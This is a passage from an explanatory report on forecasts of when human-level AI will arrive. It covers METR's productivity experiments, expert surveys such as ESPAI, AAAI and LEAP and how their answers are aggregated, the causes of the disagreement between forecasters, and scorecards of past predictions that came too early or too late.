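|---|---|---|
| Experiment, early 2025 | 16 developers | Tasks took 19% longer (range 2% to 39% longer) |
| Experiment, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Tasks took 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) |
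| Experiment, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | Tasks took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more) |
| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median self-reported speed 3 times as high, value 1.4 to 2 times |

The later experiment probably understates the benefit, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks in case METR told them to work unaided. One avoided submitting any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who valued AI highly.

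Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. With AI, seven take 19 hours and three take 2 hours, so the total falls from 200 hours to 139, or by about 30%. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5%. METR considers its own estimates a poor guide to the true effect, but thinks that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026.

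The survey has the opposite problem, because people tend to exaggerate their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The gap between speed and value is more informative. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but would never have built it without AI because it wasn't worth a week's work.

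Even where AI speeds up coding, the amount of finished software may not grow by as much. Code can pile up while people test it and decide what to release, and users may not want that much more software.

This possibility fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since a gain can shrink at each stage between writing code and someone using it. But it depends on people still doing the other stages. If AI could also review code and decide what was worth building, those stages might no longer be a bottleneck. A similar bottleneck at an AI company would slow self-improvement, yet METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. AI companies may be unusual because they can use their own product immediately, without a customer's permission.

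AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are speed limits on its progress. The two sides disagree partly because they mean different kinds of AI. Past technologies spread only as people learned to use them, whereas an AI that was better than any expert could do much of the reorganising itself. Factories, regulators and customers would still delay it.

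Narayanan allows for this possibility, since he thinks his view holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. The exception is reasonable, but it makes his view harder to refute, because he could count any very fast change as the exception. A fair test would therefore be fast change without self-improvement. He and Kapoor would be wrong if AI took over most of the work in a regulated profession such as law or accountancy within two years of passing its exams, while AI research went no faster than before. A study that found software releases and use rising as quickly as coding activity would be weaker evidence against them.

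### What "superhuman" leaves out

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objects to how people talk about these machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a 2023 conference how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". A machine can be superhuman at a task, as a calculator is, without being more than human. She thinks people who confuse the two come to value human agency and judgement less.

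Her distinction is sound, but it doesn't affect the forecast dates much. The forecasters define their milestones by what an AI can do, so a machine with no feelings could meet them all. It could also be dangerous, and Vallor agrees with Bengio about the risks of putting unpredictable AI in charge of weapons and infrastructure.

The qualities machines lack would delay the milestones only if some work depends on them. For example, a grieving patient may want comfort from someone who can grieve, and better wording from a machine would not provide that. Such work may account for much of what people care about, but it is probably a small part of what the forecasts cover.

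Vallor's claim that the word "superhuman" does harm is testable. It would be wrong if people who often heard AI called superhuman trusted their own judgement, and valued other people's, as much as everyone else did. No mathematical proof or benchmark score could refute her, because she isn't predicting that machines will fail.

### Direction, speed and scale

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), offers a useful way to sort these objections. It describes three beliefs that many people in AI hold: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each belief makes one claim about the direction of change and another about its speed and scale. For example, someone can accept that AI will do more and more of the research needed to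 improve it and still expect the speed-up to be modest.

Williams favours what he calls responsible scepticism. Sceptics of this kind accept that AI is improving rapidly, and they don't assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never copy. They doubt the predicted speed and scale of change, partly because changes this large and fast are rare, so predictions of them need strong evidence. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and its effects more gradual than its proponents expect.

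Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits this description, and so do most arguments about missing ingredients, because an ingredient missing today might be found in 2028 or 2045. Newport comes closer to disputing the direction, since he doubts that superintelligence is possible at all. In the METR experiments, the move from a 19% slowdown to a probable speed-up is evidence about direction, while the small measured gains are only weak evidence about scale because of selection.

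Agreeing on where AI is heading does little to settle when it will get there. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 shares Kokotajlo's view of the direction but disagrees with him about nearly everything that matters for a forecast of 2030. Williams thinks the agreement still matters for policy. He finds none of the sceptical arguments he knows decisive, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that the early forecasts may be right, and governments should give that possibility serious weight.

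The direction could also be wrong. The clearest evidence would be AI's time horizons and its results on new problems staying flat for several years while the companies kept adding chips and researchers. A single disappointing model would not be enough, nor would a pause the companies chose for safety.

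## What surveys of experts say about timelines

Most of the dates so far come from people who chose to publish a forecast. Surveys reach hundreds or thousands of experts, including many who would never publish one. The largest surveys of AI researchers put even odds of human-level AI well after 2030. Their dates have been moving earlier, but they depend heavily on how the organisers word the question and combine the answers.

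### The early surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed about 170 people in 2012 and 2013, many of whom they found through conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI. The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and 90% by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within another 30 years, a slower transition than the explosion within months or a few years that some forecasters now describe.

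The longest-running survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace leads at the research project AI Impacts. Its definition of HLMI is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's because it covers every task, not just most professions. The 352 researchers in the first round, in 2016, gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. A later date makes sense for a harder milestone, though the two samples also differed.

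In 2022, 738 researchers answered nearly the same questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059 as the date for a 50% chance, later corrected slightly to 2060. The date had therefore moved only one year earlier after six years of progress in AI.

Each ESPAI round invites researchers who have published recently, so forecasts could change between rounds because new people answered or because people changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a separate survey from late 2019 that partly avoided this problem by surveying people again who had answered an earlier one.

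### Thirteen years earlier in a single year

In October 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2,778 researchers took part in the third round. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

AI Impacts had expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The answers to narrower questions changed much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do the task moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Researchers already expected most of these tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move. But the comparison suggests that researchers' general view of AI changed more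 than their view of what it would soon be able to do.

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant chance of about 2.8% a year comes close to both figures and implies about an 18% chance by the end of 2030. This estimate is only an interpolation, but it means that the researchers, as a group, thought early arrival was unlikely and did not rule it out. HLMI also requires better robots than today's.

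AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, indicates that expected dates moved earlier again. But the researchers answered before nearly all the progress that changed other forecasters' minds in 2026.

### How three answers become one curve

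A single date such as 2047 is calculated from partial forecasts, because the organisers ask each person for only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, divides the calculation into two steps, both of which require judgement: fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then combining everyone's curves into one.

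Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers, its shape and its scale. With a shape of 3 and a scale of *θ* years, the chance of arrival within *t* years is:

P(within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*θ*) × (1 + *t*/*θ* + (*t*/*θ*)²/2)

Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points. With *θ* set to 8, the curve comes fairly close, giving 13%, 46% and 95%, and the researcher's median moves from 20 years away to about 21.

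An error of one year hardly matters, but the fit can matter a lot for people who expect a long wait. For example, a researcher might answer 1% within 10 years, 5% within 20 and 20% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 2 comes within one percentage point of all three answers and puts the median 102 years away. A lognormal curve, another common choice, fits just as well but puts the median about 125 years away. The researcher never said when the chance would reach 50%, so the estimated date depends on which curve is used.

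A gamma curve also climbs to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI has a real chance of never arriving, except by placing the arrival very far in the future.

The second step can change the date even when nobody disputes the individual curves. Here are five invented researchers.

| Researcher | Chance by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | Own year for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
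| A | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 2030 |
| B | 35% | 65% | 80% | 90% | 2035 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 2040 |
| D | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% | 2095 |
| E | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 2150 |
| Average | 21% | 41% | 52% | 60% | |

The same answers give three different dates, depending on how they are combined. The middle researcher, C, gives even odds by 2040. Averaging the probabilities, as Grace and colleagues do, produces a curve that reaches 50% in about 2048. Averaging the five dates in the last column gives 2070, because the two late forecasts raise the average.

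Averaging probabilities takes everyone's doubts into account, whereas the middle researcher's date would stay the same if D and E had said "never". But the average can look like a typical opinion when hardly anyone holds it. In the table, A and B account for about four-fifths of the 21% chance by 2030. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the real survey may likewise come from a minority who thought it quite likely, rather than from thousands of researchers who each thought it possible.

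### The same event, decades apart

The wording of the questions changed the forecast dates more than a year of AI progress did. Grace and colleagues randomly split the sample in half. One half named the year by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away.

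Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The shift to earlier dates since 2022 is too large for this choice to explain, because even 34 years is less than the 37 years the previous round gave with both versions combined.

The gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour was much larger, even though the two are nearly the same event. The dates for some single tasks were also hard to reconcile with the date for HLMI.

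| Question in the 2023 survey | Even odds by |
|---|---|
| HLMI, when researchers named years | 2040 |
| HLMI, both versions combined | 2047 |
| Solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 |
| HLMI, when researchers gave probabilities | 2057 |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The sample predicted that machines would solve a famous mathematical problem three years after they could beat people at every task. These forecasts are inconsistent, because solving such a problem is one of the tasks that people do. Different researchers answered the two questions, so this doesn't prove that any one of them was inconsistent. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the results "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

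The 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour is consistent with other rounds of the survey, which found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016 and more than a century in 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they list several differences between the questions that might explain it. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers who got the question about full automation had first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers could be automated, and had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Some may also have thought only of physical work when they considered occupations, or may have estimated when machines would be used rather than when they would be feasible, despite the instructions.

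Thinking about particular jobs could justifiably push respondents' dates later by reminding them of obstacles they had overlooked. It could also mislead them, because a hard case that comes to mind easily may seem harder than it is. The jobs they named as likely to be among the last automated give some reason to doubt the later dates. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and health care with 56, whereas many forecasts of early arrival depend on AI automating software and AI research before most other work.

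Another reason to distrust 2116 is that it was 93 years away in 2023, while respondents who were asked about set years usually gave probabilities for no more than 50 years ahead. For many of them, the date at which the probability reached 50% therefore came largely from the fitted curve.

News reports usually give only the HLMI date. AI Impacts admitted in 2022 that its headline forecast was biased because it left out the answers on full automation. If the two questions describe the same event, one simple remedy is to average the two curves. The HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047. The curve for full automation passes 10% in 2037 and reaches 50% only in 2116, so it is probably at about 15% in 2047. Averaging the two with equal weight gives human-level machines about a 33% chance of arriving by 2047, rather than 50%.

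Some critics object to the wording of ESPAI's questions about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking researchers for the probability of human extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Asking when HLMI will arrive could have a similar effect, since the wording implies that it will.

### The people who don't answer

Only about 15% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspects that researchers who aren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. The commenter credits the organisers with trying to reduce this bias but remains sceptical of surveys with such low response rates.

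A large sample doesn't correct for the researchers who didn't respond. The 15% who did respond gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. If the other 85% would have given it 30%, the figure for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 30%, or 33%. Nobody has shown that the missing researchers were that sceptical, but the number of responses doesn't rule it out.

Sarma and colleagues add that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field, since optimists are more likely to join it. The sampling could also have the opposite bias, because ESPAI finds its participants through published papers and so probably misses many people at the leading companies who work on unpublished models. These people have seen the most recent progress, but they also have the most reason to believe in their employers' plans.

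Within the sample, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from other regions. Individual forecasts ranged widely, but only 10% of those Grace and colleagues asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date, so many apparently did not know how divided their field was.

Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would be of limited use because, as Grace and colleagues point out, they are experts in AI, not in forecasting. A researcher may know why a model fails at a task and still be poor at predicting when someone will fix it, particularly if the timing depends on investment or the supply of chips.

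### Doubts about current methods

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, mostly AI researchers, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely.

The question had no date in it, although people often cite this result as evidence against early dates. A researcher who thinks AGI needs a new idea might expect someone to find it in 2028 or in 2060. The result fits easily with the 2047 date for HLMI, which leaves more than twenty years for new methods. It also fits Hassabis's forecast of AGI by about 2030 if researchers find the missing ideas quickly.

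The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. Some respondents may have thought only of training larger language models, while others may have included reinforcement learning and agents that use tools. AI companies have changed their methods considerably since the survey, and a respondent could reasonably count those changes as either scaling or new ideas. The AAAI survey is therefore good evidence that most of these respondents distrusted one route to AGI, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

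### A panel that answers again and again

LEAP avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the panel new questions every month or so since the summer of 2025, and it published the first full report that November. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists.

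In both the first and eighth waves, panellists forecast AI's effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Since these were the same people, the rise can't come from a change in the sample, as it could in ESPAI.

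In the survey's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. That date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date omit the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Accounting for it means multiplying each probability conditional on agreement by 80%.

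| By the end of | Chance if most panellists agree before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

This is why the experts' overall median falls in the late 2050s and not in 2050.

The multiplication is only approximate, because the 80% and the 50% are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Suppose the panel had three members. The first gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance by 2050. The second gives 80% and 90%, and the third 50% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 47.5%. With hundreds of panellists the error could go in either direction, and calculating its size would require the individual answers.

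The question is also about when panellists will agree that AGI exists, which could be before or after it is built. They might need a year or two of using a system before they accepted that it outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. They might also disagree for decades about whether a system with uneven abilities meets the definition, or accept a claim too early because a new model impressed them. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks experts will be slow to accept it could give a much later date.

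The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives two definitions, which makes the result harder to interpret. The main text compares AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote requires AI to outperform the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The footnote sets a higher standard of skill, although "the vast majority" may allow more exceptions than the main text does. If some panellists used the footnote's definition, they probably gave later dates than they otherwise would have.

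### What the panel expected from the trend

The panel's answers to another question in the same wave help explain why its AGI date is so late. Panellists forecast when an AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The experts expected that at the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 3.4 hours with the same reliability.

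Going from a horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours some time in 2030 would mean 1.2 doublings, each taking between two and a half years and a little over three. METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes during the survey. At the measured pace of one doubling every four to seven months, that would reach 8 hours between autumn 2026 and early 2027.

The experts therefore seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply, or gave inconsistent answers to the two questions. They may have had good reasons to doubt that the trend would last, such as the cost of training or the flaws in the test. But their late date for AGI is not independent evidence against extending the trend, because they probably chose it assuming that the trend would slow sharply. If that assumption is wrong, the AGI date should be earlier.

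The panel thought AI could matter enormously without becoming AGI. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at least as important as agriculture by 2040, but their overall chance of an agreed AGI by the end of 2039 was only about 20%. These figures are consistent if an AI could transform society while still failing at some office jobs.

Averages and medians also hide large disagreements among experts. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. AI solved one in September 2026, about a year after LEAP began.

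### A share of the panel is not a probability

A mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's first report of 2025 shows how easily readers can misunderstand forecasts about other people's opinions. The institute had described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each one as closest to reality. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario, but the report presented this figure as if the experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

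Expecting 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. One expert might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23% of the panel to exaggerate it by choosing "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. Both would answer 23%, but the first gives rapid progress no chance.

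If an expert expects an average of 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", the chance that more than half will choose it could be anywhere from zero to 46% (0.23 ÷ 0.5). If the chance were higher, those cases alone would push the average above 23%.

A reader pointed out the mistake on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the institute had posted *Introducing LEAP*, and the blogger titotal supported the criticism. The institute then corrected both the post and the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

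The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this flaw. Its 80% is the probability of a definite event, that more than half the panel will agree, though that is still a probability about what the panellists will say.

### Surveys from the autumn of 2026

Surveys since the spring have mostly covered other groups or other questions. In September, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reported that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon after. That is much earlier than LEAP's date and close to the early forecasts.

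The respondents know more about security than about building AI, so their answers add little evidence about what AI will be able to do. The survey is still useful because officials who expect AGI within a few years may act on that belief whether or not it is correct. The institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) explains that decision-makers who misjudge AI may rely on it too much in some areas and too little in others.

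In October 2026, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues) compared the views of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic, which published the study. It found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

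A Nobel-level discovery is a much narrower milestone than AGI, so the 91% is not a forecast of AGI by 2030. Anthropic's staff also differ from the public in ways that affect their answers. They can use the company's newest models before anyone else, and many write software, which AI already does well. But people who expected slow AI progress would have had less reason to join the company, and the staff gain financially if AI succeeds.

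Many more Americans expect AI to make a great scientific discovery by 2030 than expect it to do most of their own job. They may think of AI as a brilliant specialist, or they may know more about their own work than about a scientist's. Similarly, the researchers surveyed in ESPAI most often named computing and mathematics, the fields closest to their own, among the last to be automated.

The newest survey of AI researchers concerns policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in early November that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result doesn't update the dates from ESPAI or LEAP, because a researcher could hold that view while expecting AGI in 2030 or in 2060. But ESPAI's respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive on the assumption that science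 would continue without major disruption, and the slowdown that many researchers now want could break that assumption.

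## Why the forecasts differ, and whose have been more accurate

In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert dated AGI to 2050, assuming that most of the panel eventually agrees it exists. The AI Futures Project's November update gave 2027 as the year every author expected a Superhuman AI Researcher. Some of the 23-year gap comes from comparing different questions asked at different times, but most of it is real disagreement.

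### From 2050 to 2027, cause by cause

The AI Futures Project's closest equivalent to LEAP's AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which Lifland and colleagues say could automate all white-collar work. They gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so their typical median is probably around 2028. Using this milestone therefore narrows the gap by only about a year. LEAP's AGI requires less skill, but its conditions about sale, cost and the panel's agreement could add a few years. Having each group forecast the other's milestone would show how much the different definitions affect the gap.

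The forecasts were also made at different times. LEAP's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May, about six months before METR reported on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project forecast at both times, so the changes in its members' forecasts show how much the news in between could matter. In April, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033, judging from the shift they announced that month. If both now expect it in about 2028, the news brought their forecasts forward by roughly one year and five years, respectively. If LEAP's panel moved its forecast as far as Lifland did, it would still give a date in the mid-2040s.

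The panel might not change its forecast that much. When its members forecast AI's impact by 2040 for the second time, after nine months of rapid progress, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer on the ten-level scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the rest, 15% raised their answer and 11% lowered it. But those forecasts were about impact, not the date of AGI, and AI researchers' date for HLMI once moved 13 years between two surveys. The institute could find out by asking the panel the AGI question again.

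Private information is harder to assess, because outsiders can't measure the effect of evidence they haven't seen. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The AI Futures Project worked from METR's public conclusions, which LEAP's panellists can now read too. But its August forecast also drew on Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of how much AI helps researchers and on an unpublished test of research taste. People with the same information can still disagree. In August, the group's own members gave medians for the Automated Coder that were more than two years apart.

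The evidence on who joins each group is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. AI Impacts invited researchers to the 2023 ESPAI because of their publications, and their combined date for almost the same milestone was 2047. The surveys took place at different times and summarised the answers differently, but much of the 17-year difference must come from who took part.

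LEAP chose experts whom policymakers and business leaders would be likely to consult. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI, partly to write a sequel to his earlier scenario. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 would have had little reason to join. This helps explain why the groups' averages differ, but it doesn't show which group is right, since people may join a group because they already found its arguments convincing.

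The groups also seem to disagree about self-improvement. It affects the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher less than one might expect, since one of the AI Futures Project's methods extends the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line and reaches that milestone by the end of 2027. But getting from there to Top-Expert-Dominating AI within months requires acceleration. LEAP's experts gave reasons to doubt such rapid change. One of them, quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, expected "thousands (millions?) of potential bottlenecks in the economy" to appear only once other processes had become much faster.

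A conditional question would separate these two disagreements: when would LEAP's panellists expect AGI if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027? If they said 2029, they would disagree with the AI Futures Project about when AI can automate research, whereas if they still said 2045, they would disagree about what happens afterwards.

| Cause of the gap | Rough size | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
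| Different milestones | About one year, plus an unknown effect of LEAP's extra requirements | Ask each group about both milestones |
| Different dates of asking | One to five years for the AI Futures Project's own members | Ask LEAP's panel again |
| Private information | Unknown | Publish the redacted evidence |
| Who joins each group | Up to about 17 years between two other surveys | Put the same question to both groups in the same month |
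| Beliefs about self-improvement | Unknown, and it overlaps with who joins | Ask when AGI would follow a Superhuman AI Researcher |

The rows overlap, so they don't add up to 23 years. For example, people who believe in rapid self-improvement are more likely to join a group that studies it. But differences in the milestones and in when the forecasters were asked, the easiest causes to correct for, probably account for less than half of the gap.

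### The motive to promise early dates

Company leaders have an incentive to give early dates, because investors are more likely to fund a company that seems close to AGI, and recruits are more likely to join it. Mark Zuckerberg has said superintelligence is "in sight", and Meta is spending billions of dollars to build it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the boldest predictions are made partly for publicity.

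A motive for making a claim weakens it as evidence but doesn't make it false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive by 2030. If a chief executive would promise it in 90% of the cases where it is coming and 80% of the cases where it isn't, hearing the promise should raise that estimate only slightly, to 22%. If a forecaster with nothing to sell would predict it in 60% of the cases where it is coming and 20% of the cases where it isn't, hearing the prediction should raise the estimate from 20% to 43%.

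The leaders also don't all make the same claim. Gizmodo notes that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce has compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis. Google DeepMind would benefit from a reputation for rapid progress as much as its rivals, yet in October it reported no significant speed-up. Critics can have interests too. LeCun, for example, chairs a company whose approach will look better if language models fall short of expectations.

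How much to discount the leaders' claims is partly an empirical question, because some of their dates have now passed.

### Forecasts that were too early

AI Forecast Ledger had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Four were wrong, and all four were too early.

- In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists instead rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023.
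- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

Amodei's forecast looks less mistaken now than it did in 2025, because AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026. Hinton made a different kind of error, because even if AI reads scans better than doctors, radiologists do other work and hospitals can order more scans.

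Only Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction was correct. In a bet with Paul Christiano, he said AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and in July 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard with 35 points out of 42.

The website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so its score of one in five may understate how accurate early forecasters have been. Todd found that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take between six and 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

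The dates for their boldest claims have not yet passed. Amodei said at Davos in 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and the later date is still a year away. Altman thought AGI would probably arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### Forecasts that were too late

Todd's October 2026 review covers his own predictions as well as those of researchers, superforecasters and the public. Most were too cautious.

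| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in spring 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
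| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 (median of AI researchers, asked in December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | No (most forecasters, including Todd) | None so far |

Todd had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, so AI was more than three years ahead of a forecast that was already bolder than most. He gives two reasons for his mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. On a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first rise and then expects 10% to become only 12% will soon be forecasting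 scores that are far too low.

The experts' error on time horizons is easier to excuse. When LEAP's survey opened in April 2026, the record time horizon at 80% reliability was 1.5 hours. At the long-run pace METR had measured, doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is what the median expert predicted. But before the survey closed, METR tested Claude Mythos and found that its time horizon was already close to 3.4 hours.

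The same panel had been even further off on programming. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that this meant solving five of the 15 problems, only two more than earlier models had solved between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than it appears from the percentages.

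Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly AI would progress in mathematics. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that rank by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who forecast such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true just over a year after Schmidt made it.

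LeCun made a similar mistake about language models and physical reasoning. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that even a far more powerful model trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains it. By the following year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. His wider claim that language models can't handle the physical world is still unsettled, because describing how an object moves is much easier than steering a robot around a table.

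Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and his review's finding that most people were too cautious supports that case. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he reports his own errors in detail and names one of his forecasts that may prove too high, a median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026. Others who have scored forecasts have also found that most people were too cautious.

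### How superforecasters missed the AI questions

A 2022 tournament provides a test that Todd did not help design. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and disease, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to AI achievements that later occurred.

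| What AI achieved | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
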